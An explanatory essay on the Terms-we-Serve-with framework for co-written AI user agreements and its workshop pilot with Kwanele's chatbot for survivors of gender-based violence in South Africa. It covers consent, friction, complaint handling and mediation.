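# The Terms-we-Serve-with pilot with Kwanele's chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence

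## Kwanele's chatbot and the case against ordinary terms of service

Terms-we-Serve-with (TwSw) is a framework for writing user agreements together with the people an AI system affects. Bogdana Rakova, Megan Ma and Renee Shelby proposed it in 2022 as a replacement for terms of service, a contract that a company sets and users can accept or decline but not negotiate. Its one documented trial was a virtual workshop with Kwanele – Bringing Women Justice, a South African non-profit that was building an AI chatbot to help women and children report gender-based violence. The workshop produced design proposals rather than a finished agreement.

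### Kwanele and its chatbot

Leonora Tima started Kwanele in 2020, after someone killed her 19-year-old relative, who was nine months pregnant, and left her body beside a highway near Cape Town. The killer was never caught, and no news outlet covered the death. In the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy*, Tima attributes the lack of coverage to the high number of such cases. Kwanele means "enough" in isiXhosa, according to *Leveraging technology for seamless communication*, an interview with Tima. The organisation has been called GRIT (Gender Rights in Tech) since 2024.

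In 2022 the Human Sciences Research Council, a public research body, ran South Africa's first national study of gender-based violence. It estimated that 35.5% of women, about 7.84 million, have experienced physical or sexual violence in their lifetime (The Citizen, *GBV*). The police counted 581 killings of women between July and September 2026 (John, *South Africa*, 2026). Only some of the violence reported to the police reaches the courts. In *Nearly 20 000 GBVF cases did not result in arrests or prosecution*, Mazibuko (2026) found the most cases in KwaZulu-Natal, followed by Gauteng (GBVF stands for gender-based violence and femicide).

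Tima's team asked more than 800 people in the townships around Cape Town how they used their phones to talk about violence and what stopped them from seeking help. Many distrusted the police. Some women had named their abusers on Facebook and then received defamation papers. High-school students told Tima that Facebook was their main source of information about the legal system, which she calls "most horrifying" in Mozilla's *Making trustworthy chatbots to support women plagued by violence and abuse*. Kwanele therefore set out to give people a safe way to report violence and to help them carry a case through to a successful prosecution. Wits Vuvuzela's *GBV panic button an app that saves lives* (2024) describes the panic button in Kwanele's mobile app, which called out a private armed response team. The chatbot was to supply the legal information.

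Kwanele first tried a support-desk tool that its staff filled with ready-made answers, but found it too limited. Grand Challenges' grant entry *Kwanele Chat Bot* describes a later plan to connect GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to WhatsApp and Facebook. The intended users included high-school learners, survivors, LGBTQIA+ people and sex workers. Tima points out that developers design most such models for native English speakers, while South Africa has 11 main languages. Digital Street SA's *SA NPO leads the way in AI technology for social change* reports that Kwanele therefore worked with young people in Gugulethu and at a high school in Nyanga to collect the words they use when asking for help, and built those words into the chatbot.

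The chatbot was meant to do the work of three professions. It would act as a legal analyst, putting legislation into plain language, including the Protection from Harassment Act and the main statute on sexual offences. It would act as a crisis response social worker, guiding people through reporting violence and finding help. It would also act as a mental health therapist, talking with victims whom *Terms-we-Serve-with* (Rakova, Shelby and Ma, 2023) describes as being in a psychologically and potentially physically vulnerable state.

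A mistake in each job would harm the user in a different way. A wrong legal answer could make her lose a case or get her sued. If the chatbot told her she could safely name her abuser online, for example, she could face the kind of defamation claim that Tima kept hearing about. Lisa Vetten, a South African specialist in gender-based violence, told the BBC that she worries when chatbots give women "very confident answers to their legal problems". A user who turned to the chatbot because she did not know the law would struggle to catch the error.

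If a woman describes an attack in progress and the chatbot accurately explains how to apply for a protection order, the answer doesn't address her emergency, and correcting it later doesn't make up for the delay.

Failures in the therapist's role are harder to see. A cold or garbled reply to a survivor's first disclosure might contain nothing false and still persuade her not to tell anyone else. Vetten would object even to a chatbot that made no errors, because in her view people who have been through violence need help to trust and feel safe with other people, which a chatbot could not give them. Tima, however, says people like talking to AI because they don't feel judged by it. Both could be right if a chatbot makes the first disclosure easier but does little to help with what has to come after it.

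### The objection to terms of service

A company launching such a chatbot would usually present users with terms of service first. Rakova, then a Senior Trustworthy AI Fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, led the collaboration with Kwanele. Ma was a fellow at CodeX, Stanford Law School's centre for legal informatics. Shelby researched responsible innovation at Google. ACLS's *Renee Shelby* (2019), a fellowship notice, describes her doctoral research on technology that activists redesign to fight sexual assault.

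Their objection rests on two elements of a contract. The first is mutual assent, or a "meeting of the minds", which means that both parties understand the bargain and agree to it. The second is consideration, which is what each party gives up in return for a benefit. In a simple sale, the buyer gives money and gets the goods, and both sides can see the exchange. Terms of service are a contract of adhesion, in which one party has far more power than the other to set the terms. The user knows that she gains the use of the product, but she seldom knows what she gives up, partly because the terms are long and technical and partly because companies scatter them over privacy policies, community guidelines and other documents. Rakova and colleagues argue that if she does not know her side of the exchange, she cannot have given reliable consideration and has not really assented.

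They draw on Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, to trace how the fiction grew. When software came in a box, the buyer accepted a shrinkwrap licence by tearing open the plastic. With clickwrap, the user accepts by clicking a button. With browserwrap, visiting the website counts as acceptance, so she cannot see the terms without first agreeing to them. At each step, the act that counts as agreement got smaller and gave the company less evidence of what the user understood. Companies can also change the terms later without explicitly telling her, which the first of three posts on TwSw for the Mozilla Foundation illustrates with a Darth Vader meme about altering the deal.

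The liability clause may be the worst one for someone harmed by a chatbot. Many terms of service contain an indemnification clause, in which the user agrees not to hold the company liable for loss or damage when the product fails. In Kwanele's case, such a clause would leave the survivor to bear the lost lawsuit, the lost hour and the lost trust. Rakova and colleagues add that user agreements mostly deal with privacy and barely cover other kinds of algorithmic harm, which is harm from the way an automated system is built, used or fails. For example, a speech system may work badly for one group of speakers. Some of the people affected never agreed to any terms. When a university imposes exam-monitoring software on its students, they bear the risks of a deal between the university and the vendor.

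As evidence that ordinary people can take part in writing a contract, Rakova and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Z. J. Eigen. Eigen found that people engaged actively with a contract when they knew the relevant conditions and could change even one term. This supports the claim that a chance to negotiate makes people pay attention, but it does not show that the resulting terms protect them better.

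The complaint is about individual assent, but the proposed remedy is largely collective, because representatives of a community help to draft the agreement. A woman who opens the chatbot would still be given terms that other people wrote and negotiated, though she might have much better reason to trust them. The legal history also comes mainly from the United States, whereas South African law would govern a dispute between Kwanele and its users.

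### What reporting apps do with survivors' data

Shelby had already studied two American tools of this kind, Callisto and Spot. Callisto, run by a non-profit, lets university users record an assault and uses a matching algorithm to look for other records that identify the same perpetrator. Spot is a workplace chatbot that interviews employees about harassment and other misconduct and passes reports to managers and human resources staff. For *The Datafication of #MeToo*, Henne, Shelby and Harb (2022) read both tools' privacy policies and terms of use, reviewed 273 articles and 15 videos about them, and walked through the apps where they could. They could not closely examine the algorithms.

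The researchers concluded that the policies did more to secure the operators' rights over survivors' data than to protect survivors. Callisto's policy allowed it to keep some or all of a user's data after she closed her account. Both tools shared data with Google, Facebook, Twitter and the email company Mailchimp. Spot collected users' gender but not their race, which the researchers thought treated all survivors as though they were white. Take-it-or-leave-it terms are especially coercive where an employer makes Spot the formal channel for complaints, because an employee who rejects them can't report harassment through that channel.

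Callisto has a fair answer to part of this. Matching works only if old records stay in the system, since a second survivor may come forward years after the first. Callisto also encrypts the records, and a lawyer it has vetted can read a perpetrator's details only once another user has named the same person. Google Analytics received information from Callisto about visits to the site. But even a visit to a site for reporting rape is sensitive information, and few users would expect an advertising company to hold it.

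The Mozilla Foundation's case study of the Kwanele workshop summarizes the criticism as three charges against app builders: they extract users' data, sometimes in non-transparent ways; they sell the data, often without users' knowledge; and they may profit from giving only superficial attention to sexism, racism and ableism. The evidence about the two apps does not fully support the charge of selling data. Henne and colleagues document data sharing with analytics and marketing firms and argue that those firms profit from the data, but this is not the same as selling survivors' reports.

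Unlike both tools, Kwanele is not imposed on anyone by a university or employer, but it also depends on outside money. In September 2024 Callisto announced that a funding crisis would probably force it to close, and acknowledged the stress the uncertainty caused survivors. It seems to have stayed open, since Civic Tech Field Guide's *Callisto Vault* still listed the service as active in March 2026. Kwanele has relied on funders such as Mozilla and the Gates Foundation. A survivor who leaves evidence with an organisation like this needs to know what will happen to that evidence if the grants stop.

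### The five dimensions and how they changed

The authors' answer is an agreement with five parts, which they call dimensions. They see it as a form of algorithmic reparation, the aim of naming and undoing harms that automated systems cause to groups already disadvantaged. In the 2023 paper the dimensions are:

- Co-constitution: affected communities help draft the user agreement and receive payment for the work.
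- Friction: the agreement brings conflicts into the open, whether between the parties or between a user and a failing system. The word also covers a deliberate pause in the design that makes a user stop and think.
- Informed refusal: people can decline or withdraw from a system, or part of it, knowing what is at stake. This right continues after they sign up.
- Complaint: the agreement sets out how users report harm and how the organisation must respond. Trusted third parties outside the company should keep some of the reporting channels.
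- Disclosure-centered mediation: the organisation admits its error, apologises and talks with the person it harmed through a neutral third party. The model comes from disputes over medical mistakes.

The list of dimensions took about a year to settle. *Terms-we-Serve-with* (Rakova, Ma and Shelby, 2022), a short manifesto from June of that year, gave the first version, and the Mozilla blog series revised it. The rows below pair each dimension with its closest match in the other versions.

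| Manifesto, June 2022 | Mozilla blog series | Paper, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-constitution | Co-constitution | Co-constitution |
| Productive friction | Speculative friction | Addressing friction |
| Veto power | Veto power | Informed refusal |
| Verification | Complaint | Complaint |
| Accountability | Disclosure-centered mediation | Disclosure-centered mediation |

Accountability already meant mediation and apology in the manifesto, so the last row is mostly a change of name. The move from verification to complaint is more substantial. Verification relied on computable contracts, which are contract terms written as code that automatically checks whether a system complies. In the manifesto's example, the contract would check each estimate of landowners' carbon credits made by software from MetaForest, an invented company. Code can test a number against a rule, but it is much less able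 to tell whether a reply to a rape survivor was cruel, so relying on people's reports makes sense for a chatbot like Kwanele's. The drawback is that the organisation finds out about a harm only after somebody has suffered it and taken the trouble to report it.

Veto power also weakened somewhat when it became refusal. MetaForest's agreement specified when the company would have to take a model out of service. Rakova's 2023 workshop abstract, *Terms-we-Serve-with*, and the full paper both use an idea of refusal that draws on work about a person's right to say no. The full paper adds collective forms, such as community-led audits and rewards for people who find faults, but neither lets people switch a system off. The workshop with Kwanele took place before the change, and its participants discussed human oversight of the chatbot under the heading of veto power.

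## How the workshop was run and what it proposed on consent

### Participants, method and date

Rakova and colleagues recruited 15 experts in AI transparency and accountability through Mozilla's Trustworthy AI Working Group, a network that had supported volunteer and non-profit AI projects since 2020. The experts included members of Kwanele's team, academics, policymakers and people from civil society. They met online and split into five breakout groups, one for each dimension of TwSw. Each group had an hour, a list of discussion questions and a moderator who took notes.

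Kwanele had joined the working group to find people who could advise it on ethical AI. Mozilla Foundation's *Kwanele App* describes a series of virtual workshops, probably including the TwSw session, and mentions earlier research with the app's intended users. The working group also helped Kwanele build the chatbot, which at that stage ran on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

Rakova and colleagues give no date for the workshop, but it probably took place between September 2022 and April 2023. Mozilla Foundation's *Join Cohort 3 of the MozFest Trustworthy AI Working Groups* lists Kwanele's pilot among the projects of a cohort that held its first call on 15 September 2022. MozFest (2023), Mozilla's festival, later listed the Kwanele app on the programme for the cohort's demo day. Rakova's 2023 workshop abstract, which cites web pages she opened on 30 April 2023, treats the discussion as finished.

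The researchers chose the 15 experts for what they knew, not at random, which is called purposive sampling. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but it can't show how common an opinion is. The groups used design fiction, a method in which people treat an imagined product as if it existed and discuss what would happen when somebody used it. In a later post for the Mozilla Foundation, Rakova compares the imagined objects to props that give people something definite to argue about and aren't meant as predictions. The method suited the project because Kwanele was still building the chatbot.

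Rakova and colleagues then used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages in the notes and group the labels into themes. "Reflexive" means that researchers treat their own judgement as part of the analysis, so they don't aim for a result that any other reader would reproduce. The team worked inductively, drawing the themes from the notes without a list fixed in advance. However, the groups had been answering questions arranged by the framework's five dimensions, so the notes were likely to stay close to those dimensions. The close fit between the themes and the framework is therefore weak evidence for the framework.

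The analysis produced five themes. Two concern consent and the interface, and the other three concern what happens after a user reports a harm.

### Who should help write the agreement

The co-constitution group looked for ways to involve people throughout the chatbot's life. The Mozilla Foundation case study lists the stages as design, development and deployment, followed by continuous evaluation, audit and monitoring. Survivors who join at the design stage could ask whether the chatbot needs a user's location at all. If they join after the launch, they can still improve the wording of a consent screen, but Kwanele has already decided what data the chatbot collects.

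The group's questions came from the first Mozilla Foundation post on TwSw. They cover who takes part, what reward they get and who is missing, including "unintended users" whom the system affects. For this chatbot, an obvious unintended user is an abuser who picks up a survivor's phone. The drafters of the agreement would have to plan for him, even though nobody would invite him to help write it.

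The case study doesn't name the groups who should do the drafting. In the full paper, Rakova and colleagues say that developers in general should put communities that already face systemic inequality first, and should consult people who know the field and its power relations. For Kwanele, this would mean involving survivors, including the LGBTQIA+ people and sex workers it hoped to reach, as well as the social workers and lawyers who take over where the chatbot stops. Together they would decide what the chatbot is for and how Kwanele should respond when the chatbot fails.

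Rakova and colleagues accept that participation can do harm. An organisation may consult people mainly to look accountable, and taking part is riskier for some communities than for others. A survivor who attends a drafting session might have to explain her absence to the man she lives with, or talk about an assault in front of strangers. Discussing fictional characters can help survivors avoid describing their own assaults. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025), which covers a later assessment of the same chatbot, found that the characters let participants give detailed criticism while protecting their psychological safety.

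### Eigen's experiment on choosing a term

The experiment that Rakova and colleagues cite in support of co-constitution comes from Eigen's *Experimental Evidence of the Relationship between Reading the Fine Print and Performance* (2012). *The Behavioral Theory of Contract*, Eigen's 2009 doctoral thesis, describes at length what seems to be the same experiment.

Eigen recruited 1,860 people through web advertisements for a survey about work, with a free DVD as the reward. He designed the survey to make them want to quit. It had 480 questions, each on its own page, with a four-second wait between pages, and participants did not know how long it was. He randomly assigned them to four groups. Everyone who signed a contract promised to finish the survey, and Eigen counted how many questions each person answered before first trying to leave.

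| Group | What people saw before the survey | Average questions answered before trying to quit |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | Nothing to sign | 78.1 |
| Boilerplate | Standard terms in a scroll box, with the promise to finish in the fifth paragraph | 82.4 |
| Trivial choice | A choice between follow-up emails and mailed offers, then the terms | 91.9 |
| Choice of the key term | A choice between promising to finish and giving up their pick of DVD, then the terms | 106.8 |

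People who chose the key term answered significantly more questions than people who got the boilerplate. The trivial choice made no significant difference, and the boilerplate group did no better than people who had signed nothing.

Rakova and colleagues describe this as a chance to change a single term, but participants only chose between two terms that Eigen had written. He also excluded the 26 people who gave up their choice of DVD, so everyone left in that group had expressly agreed to finish. This may explain part of the gap.

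The effect of choosing a term is also hard to separate from the effect of noticing it. People in the boilerplate group who spent time scrolling through the contract answered roughly as many questions as people who had chosen the key term. *When and Why Individuals Obey Contracts* (Eigen, 2012), a second article on an online experiment, reports that both taking part in a negotiation and seeing a term beforehand make compliance more likely. In the thesis, people who chose the key term spent less time on the full contract, about 30 seconds compared with 92 seconds in the boilerplate group.

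The larger problem is that Eigen measured how well signers kept their promise to the party that wrote the contract. A company could use the same effect to hold users to terms that harm them. A survivor needs to know whether Kwanele will keep its side of the agreement, which Eigen did not test. For Kwanele, the experiment mainly supports prominently showing a user the most important term, such as who will see her messages, and letting her decide it.

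### Pauses that are worth the user's time

In the second Mozilla Foundation post on TwSw, Rakova points out that a consent box is itself a form of friction because it slows people down. The friction group looked for pauses that would benefit the user. Participants started with nudges (features that steer people without forcing them) they had met in other chatbots, such as walkthroughs and pop-ups with consent policies. They then imagined nudges for a chatbot that deals with violence. The case study's two examples are self-care reminders and warnings about how the service shares a user's data and with whom.

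The case study gives no wording for either. A self-care reminder might suggest a break after a user has described an assault, and tell her that she can come back without starting again. Rakova notes in Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluating LLMs through a federated scenario writing approach*, an account of later workshops on the chatbot, that having to repeat a story could retraumatise the person telling it, which is a reason to include that assurance.

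The data warning is simpler in principle, because a user can decide what to type once she knows who may read it, but it is still easy to get wrong. Data & Society ran an assessment with Rakova and Kwanele from November 2023 to February 2024. Participants found the privacy messages in the chatbot, by then called Zuzi, confusing and sometimes contradictory. Zuzi told users not to share personal details and then asked for their location so that it could recommend services. Participants also said that people often share devices at home, and that an abuser could monitor a phone or delete conversations. A warning that lists only Kwanele and its partners as possible readers would omit the abuser, whom the user may have most reason to fear.

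### Refusal, human oversight and the police

In their 2023 paper, Rakova and colleagues want refusal to be accompanied by a search for fair alternatives. This is hard for Kwanele, which began by supporting survivors one to one on WhatsApp and, according to Data & Society, developed the chatbot because it could not offer that support at scale or after hours. A woman who refuses the chatbot at two in the morning may have nobody else to ask. Her right to opt out is much more useful if Kwanele can offer her a person, even if only the next day.

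In a post for Stanford's CodeX centre, Rakova later drafted sample clauses for AI companies in general. One would let users negotiate their terms through a third-party tool and keep negotiating as their circumstances change. Another would let users who want to opt out or refuse a specific term give their reasons, which the company would use to improve its systems. As drafted, though, the clause doesn't commit the company to stop applying the refused term, which a survivor who objects to data sharing needs far more than a chance to explain her reasons.

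The workshop's refusal group, which was still called "veto power", spent much of its effort on human oversight. It considered what kinds of user feedback would help people keep enough control over the AI, who needs to see that feedback and who should not. For Kwanele, this meant designing a way for feedback to shape the chatbot during development and, above all, during monitoring and audits after launch. Participants also discussed how to find and reduce bias in large language models. This kind of oversight mostly protects future users, since a woman's objection to a reply may lead to a better reply for someone else later.

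According to the Mozilla Foundation case study, the group also discussed "challenges with what data is shared with the police", but the case study records no proposal on the subject. This may be the most difficult consent question Kwanele faces. Kwanele wants reports to end in successful prosecutions, so the police will need some of what users disclose. But many of the people Tima's team interviewed distrusted the police, and a woman may want to learn her rights without opening a case. Agreeing to chat can't count as agreeing to report, so she would need to decide separately when the question arises, after seeing exactly what the police would receive.

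Users' ability to withdraw consent is also limited, because Kwanele can delete its own copy of a conversation but can't remove a statement from a police file. The agreement should tell users what Kwanele would do if a court ordered it to hand over their messages, since a user's refusal might not prevent disclosure. Participants in the later assessment, two of whom were members of the police, still asked whether conversations were truly confidential and how Zuzi would ask for consent before passing a conversation to a human expert.

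### Scenarios in place of a yes/no click

The workshop produced two proposals on consent. The first was to replace yes/no decisions, which Rakova and colleagues consider an obstacle to real mutual assent, with contextual scenarios. The second was a compassion-centred interface that promotes transparency and self-care. The paper describes each in about a line, without a sample screen. For Kwanele, a contextual scenario probably means that the chatbot describes a situation the user may be in and lets her decide what should happen in it. In her CodeX post, Rakova adds that a game or quiz could help people understand terms. She cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person agrees to in a year would take nearly 76 working days.

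This example is an illustration, and its screens do not come from the workshop. A woman hears her partner shouting in the next room and opens the chatbot on a phone they share. A standard consent box says that by continuing she accepts the terms of service and privacy policy. She taps "Accept" within two seconds. She has not learned that the conversation will stay on the phone, whether Kwanele will keep her location or whether the police will see what she types. If she taps "Decline", the chatbot closes and she gets no help.

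In a scenario-based version, the first screen a survivor sees has an emergency button that she can press without agreeing to anything. Below it, the chatbot asks whether someone else could read her phone. She taps "Yes", and the chatbot stops saving the conversation on the device. It requests her location only when she asks for a shelter, and it explains why and lets her type a suburb instead. The next day, from her sister's house, she asks about laying a charge. The chatbot shows her the details that would go to the police and a note that Kwanele could not get them back afterwards. She decides to wait, and the chatbot continues to answer her legal questions.

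The second version asks the user for more decisions, but she makes each one when she can see what it is about. Users may still tap through scenarios as quickly as they tap through terms of service, and the questions themselves could hurt them. In the assessment by Data & Society, one participant felt judged and retraumatised by probing questions that resembled a police interrogation. Others found "How can I help?" alienating in a crisis and preferred warmer openings such as "What's on your mind?" The compassion-centred interface therefore affects the quality of consent, because a user who feels interrogated may leave or give whatever answer ends the questions.

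Somebody also has to decide what the chatbot does when a user skips a question. If it shares her data anyway, the scenarios have made little difference.

### Delay in a crisis

Friction takes time and attention, and a woman in immediate danger has little of either. A screen that helps other users reflect could keep her from getting help. Data & Society's participants raised two problems that make long exchanges even riskier. Abusers may notice that a woman is using her phone more, and an unstable internet connection or power supply could cut her off before she gets an answer.

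Rakova and colleagues do not address this objection in the 2023 paper, which presents slowing down as a benefit of friction. In the CodeX post, Rakova concedes that negotiating terms "will inevitably introduce friction" but argues that friction can build trust when designers anticipate it. That may be true for someone who uses a service for years, but it doesn't help a woman who needs an answer within the next minute.

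Rakova's later work comes closer to an answer. When she launched the Speculative F(r)iction Living Archive, a planned library of design frictions and fictions, she wrote for the Mozilla Foundation that communities place speed bumps selectively and that nobody wants them on every street. In Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview from a later project on the same theme, the law professor Brett Frischmann says that friction should serve a purpose and that highways calm traffic in other ways. Rakova applies a similar idea to consent when she writes about the later workshops on Zuzi. She thinks consent should meet people where they are "without putting extra burdens on them" (Mozilla Foundation).

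Selective friction seems the right principle, but Kwanele would still have to identify which users are in danger. If the chatbot infers this from a user's first message, it processes highly sensitive information before she has agreed to anything. It may also misread her, since participants in the later assessment noticed gaps in how Zuzi handled local slang and several languages. Asking her directly would add a delay.

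An emergency button on every screen, perhaps linked to the panic button in Kwanele's app, would avoid most of this. A survivor could use it without first accepting any terms, though she would have to recognise the danger herself. Most other consent questions could wait until she asks for something that requires her data. The warning about a shared phone probably can't wait, because it is of little use once her partner has read the conversation.

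## Reporting harm and answering for it

A user who understood and agreed to every term can still get a wrong or hurtful reply from the chatbot. Complaint, the fourth dimension of TwSw, covers what she can do about it. Rakova and colleagues don't expect developers to foresee every harm, so they want the people who draft the agreement to settle the complaint procedure in advance.

### What a complaint can show

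The dimension draws on the work of the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed. In *Complaint!*, a book about universities, Ahmed analyses how institutions stop complaints. She argues that people who complain learn how an institution really works. In *Complaint as Feminist Pedagogy* (2021), a post on her blog feministkilljoys, she writes that a complaints procedure can look like a flow chart with a clear route through it and still not determine what happens.

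Red Pepper's *Can't complain*, an interview with Ahmed, describes a wheelchair user whose institution gave her a room reachable only by stairs. An equality officer told her she "could just go down on her bottom". The institution was at fault both for the inaccessible room and for its equality officer's expectation that she adapt to the building.

If Kwanele followed Ahmed, it would treat a complaint about a chatbot reply as a bug report and also ask what allowed the reply to happen. Several complaints that the chatbot misreads township slang, for example, could mean that too few people from the townships had tested it. The Mozilla Foundation case study calls the ability to hear and act on such complaints a "feminist ear". Kwanele would still have to check each complaint, because some will be mistaken, such as when a user objects to a legal answer that is correct but unwelcome.

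### Why complaints go unheard

Participants in the workshop's complaint group named several things that stop AI builders from hearing complaints: a lack of awareness and of diverse perspectives, teams that work in isolation from each other, and poor communication between product teams and the support staff who deal with users. For example, a developer who has never had to hide a phone may see nothing wrong with a reply that appears on a locked screen. Support staff may hear about the problem from a frightened user but have no regular way to tell the developer.

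Kwanele is a small organisation, so silos should be less of a problem. But its chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, so some faults would lie with OpenAI, which Kwanele's support staff might have no easy way to reach.

Participants also said that a user could feel alienated if a chatbot did not understand her. This is a harm, and it makes other harms harder to find, because a woman who has described an assault and received an irrelevant answer may close the app without reporting the problem. For Kwanele, a low number of complaints could mean that the chatbot works well or that the users it fails have left. The first Mozilla Foundation post on TwSw includes discussion questions about whether people have ever given feedback to an app and, if not, what prevented them.

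Hussain and Spencer report in *Chatbots and the Complexities of Delivering AI-enabled Support to Survivors* that Chayn, a global non-profit that supports survivors of gender-based violence, took its chatbot down in 2020 after a three-year pilot. Newer language models probably misunderstand users less often, but they can also give a fluent answer to a question the user didn't ask. A user who has just been misunderstood shouldn't have to explain her complaint to the same chatbot.

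### Escalation, handling and feedback

The workshop produced three proposals on reporting. One was for clear escalation paths, or set routes for passing a complaint from the person who first receives it to someone with the power to act on it. Rakova and colleagues want these paths to suit people of different identities and communities but give no examples. A sex worker might need to complain without creating a record of her work that the police could obtain, and a high-school learner who can't take a phone call at home might need to do so in writing.

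Participants also proposed handling each complaint in four steps: confirmation, recognition, acknowledgement and follow-up. Rakova and colleagues do not define these steps, and the first three overlap in meaning. The four steps could mean that Kwanele confirms what the chatbot wrote, recognises that it harmed the user, acknowledges this to her and later tells her what has changed.

The case study suggests that either team members or community members could do this work. A survivor may find a community member easier to trust than an employee, but someone from her neighbourhood might know the man who abused her, so she should probably be able to choose between the two.

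The last reporting proposal was for better feedback loops between product teams and the frontline workers who process users' reports. A social worker may be the first to notice that three women have received the same wrong answer. She needs a way to tell the developers, and they need to tell her when they have fixed it so that she can stop warning people. Fixing an answer is harder than it was in Kwanele's earlier support-desk tool, where staff could correct a ready-made answer once. A language model composes each reply afresh, so developers would have to test the correction against many phrasings of the same question.

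### Reporting to a third party

All of this depends on Kwanele being willing to hear criticism of its product, so Rakova and colleagues want trusted third parties to run archives and knowledge hubs that accept reports of harm. They also propose open-source reporting tools and want policymakers to require third-party oversight. An outside archive could compare complaints about several chatbots and would keep its records if Kwanele ran out of money.

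A complaint about this chatbot may contain an account of a rape. Sending it to an archive would create another copy, held by an organisation that the survivor has never dealt with. An archive could learn much of what it needs from the faulty answer and a short description of the harm, without her name or her story. Kwanele would also have to ask her before sending anything, since she may want her own problem solved without contributing to a public record.

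### Disclosure, mediation and apology

Disclosure-centered mediation starts before anything goes wrong. Participants discussed what Kwanele needs to disclose, to whom, and how and when a disclosure should change. According to the case study, Kwanele's users should know that the chatbot is an automated technology and that it can connect them with local social workers. This would help a user decide how much to rely on an answer and let her know whom to contact if she doubts it.

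If the chatbot harms a survivor, a second kind of disclosure follows, in which the organisation admits the error. Rakova and colleagues recognise that disclosure alone gives her little power, because the organisation usually decides what to reveal and she has to trust it. They therefore combine it with mediation between her and Kwanele, who choose the mediator together. The proposed mediation does not involve her abuser.

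In medicine, where the model originated, an error can destroy a patient's trust in a doctor. Rakova and colleagues rely on an article by J. K. Robbennolt, which Patient Safety Learning summarises in *Apologies and medical error*. Robbennolt found that patients want explanations and apologies, and that doctors want to apologise but tend to give little information and seldom apologise fully. Doctors most often cite fear of lawsuits as the reason, although Robbennolt considers the link between apology and litigation tenuous. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, a systematic review, found that patients responded well to apologies they thought were sincere. Some also wanted to know what staff had done to correct the problem.

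In their 2022 manifesto, Rakova and colleagues preferred mediation because courts are complex and opaque and often harm the people who use them. They imagined a "Forgiveness Forum" where an organisation would apologise for algorithmic harm. Their 2023 paper refers to a dispute resolution forum. This plainer name suits Kwanele better because a survivor's family may already be pressing her to forgive.

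The comparison with medicine is weakest on who should apologise. A patient can usually identify the doctor who treated her, but a chatbot's wrong answer may result from OpenAI's model, Kwanele's instructions to it or an outdated legal text. The chatbot can't take responsibility for any of these, and an automated apology would probably make matters worse. Kwanele chose to offer the chatbot to survivors, so a person there should apologise, even when Kwanele didn't cause the technical fault.

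### An illustration: a wrong answer about a protection order

The following case is invented. A woman asks the chatbot whether she can apply for a protection order against a former partner. The chatbot misstates the law, and she concludes that she can't. Two weeks later, after he has come to her home and threatened her, a friend tells her the answer was wrong. The table follows her complaint through the steps that the workshop and the 2023 paper describe. The details in the middle column are also invented.

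| Step | What happens in the example | What the published proposals leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before use | The chatbot's first message tells her that it is automated and can connect her to a local social worker. | Whether it must also warn her that legal answers may be wrong, and when a social worker is available |
| Report | She tells the social worker about the answer and agrees to let an outside archive record the error. | Who runs the archive and what it must do with a report |
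| Escalation | The social worker sends the complaint to a lawyer who advises Kwanele. | Who has the authority to act, and how soon |
| Confirmation | The lawyer reads the saved conversation and finds the mistake. | Who decides if nobody has kept a copy |
| Recognition | Kwanele accepts that the answer left her without protection for two weeks. | Who assesses the harm, and whether she has a say |
| Acknowledgement | A staff member calls her at a safe time, admits the mistake and explains the law correctly. | The deadline for the call |
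| Feedback to developers | The product team corrects the answer and tests it with different wordings. | Who can switch off legal answers in the meantime, and whether Kwanele must warn other users |
| Mediation and apology | With a mediator she has agreed to, a Kwanele manager explains what went wrong and apologises. | Who pays the mediator, and whether a court could treat the apology as an admission |
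| Follow-up and repair | Kwanele helps her apply for the order, pays her travel costs and later tells her what it has changed. | Which remedies she can demand, and what she can do if Kwanele refuses |

The most dangerous gap is in timing. If Kwanele followed the four handling steps in the order listed, a survivor who reported a wrong legal answer might not be told the correct law until Kwanele had confirmed the error and recognised the harm. She needs that information on the day she complains, even if the apology takes another month. The agreement could set a deadline of hours for correcting a legal answer that affects someone's safety and a longer one for the investigation.

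The need for evidence also conflicts with the need for privacy. A survivor who shares her phone is safer if it doesn't save her conversations. If Kwanele keeps no copy either, she can't prove what the chatbot told her, and Kwanele can't look for other women who received the same answer. Saving only the legal question and reply, without her name, would preserve some evidence. But Kwanele couldn't contact the other women, and a general correction in the app would reach only those who opened it again.

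### Can an apology replace liability?

An organisation could offer mediation and an apology to avoid paying compensation. Teninbaum (2011), in *How Medical Apology Programs Harm Patients*, accuses American hospitals and insurers of this. He argues that their apology programmes keep injured patients away from lawyers and persuade them to accept less than they would be entitled to by law. He compares this to "cooling the mark out", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for how a swindler calms a victim who might otherwise complain.

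One of Teninbaum's examples is a patient at the University of Michigan's health system, whose doctor ordered no follow-up when she reported a lump in her breast. Two years later she was diagnosed with cancer. The health system estimated that the case should settle for $2.6 million to $3.1 million. After an apology and negotiations, she accepted $400,000 and said that she finally felt heard. She had a lawyer at the meeting, so a lack of legal help can't explain the low figure, and Teninbaum doesn't know whether her case was typical. But her satisfaction doesn't prove that the settlement was adequate.

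Teninbaum also describes a programme, run by the Colorado insurer COPIC, that excludes patients who hire a lawyer or ask for money in writing. Its payments averaged $1,820 in 2003, compared with more than $250,000 for claims COPIC handled in the traditional way. The programme also excludes deaths and the most obvious errors, which must account for some of the difference.

A veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, had a fairer arrangement. It admitted errors, told patients they could bring a lawyer and suggested that those without one get advice. Its payments were similar to those of comparable hospitals. Teninbaum therefore wants to keep apology programmes but require them to tell patients to see a lawyer before they settle. Anyone who chose not to would have to wait six months before settling.

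Rakova and colleagues do not include legal advice in their account of mediation. The omission is more serious at Kwanele than it would be at a hospital, because a survivor may depend on Kwanele for legal information. She would need a lawyer with no connection to the organisation.

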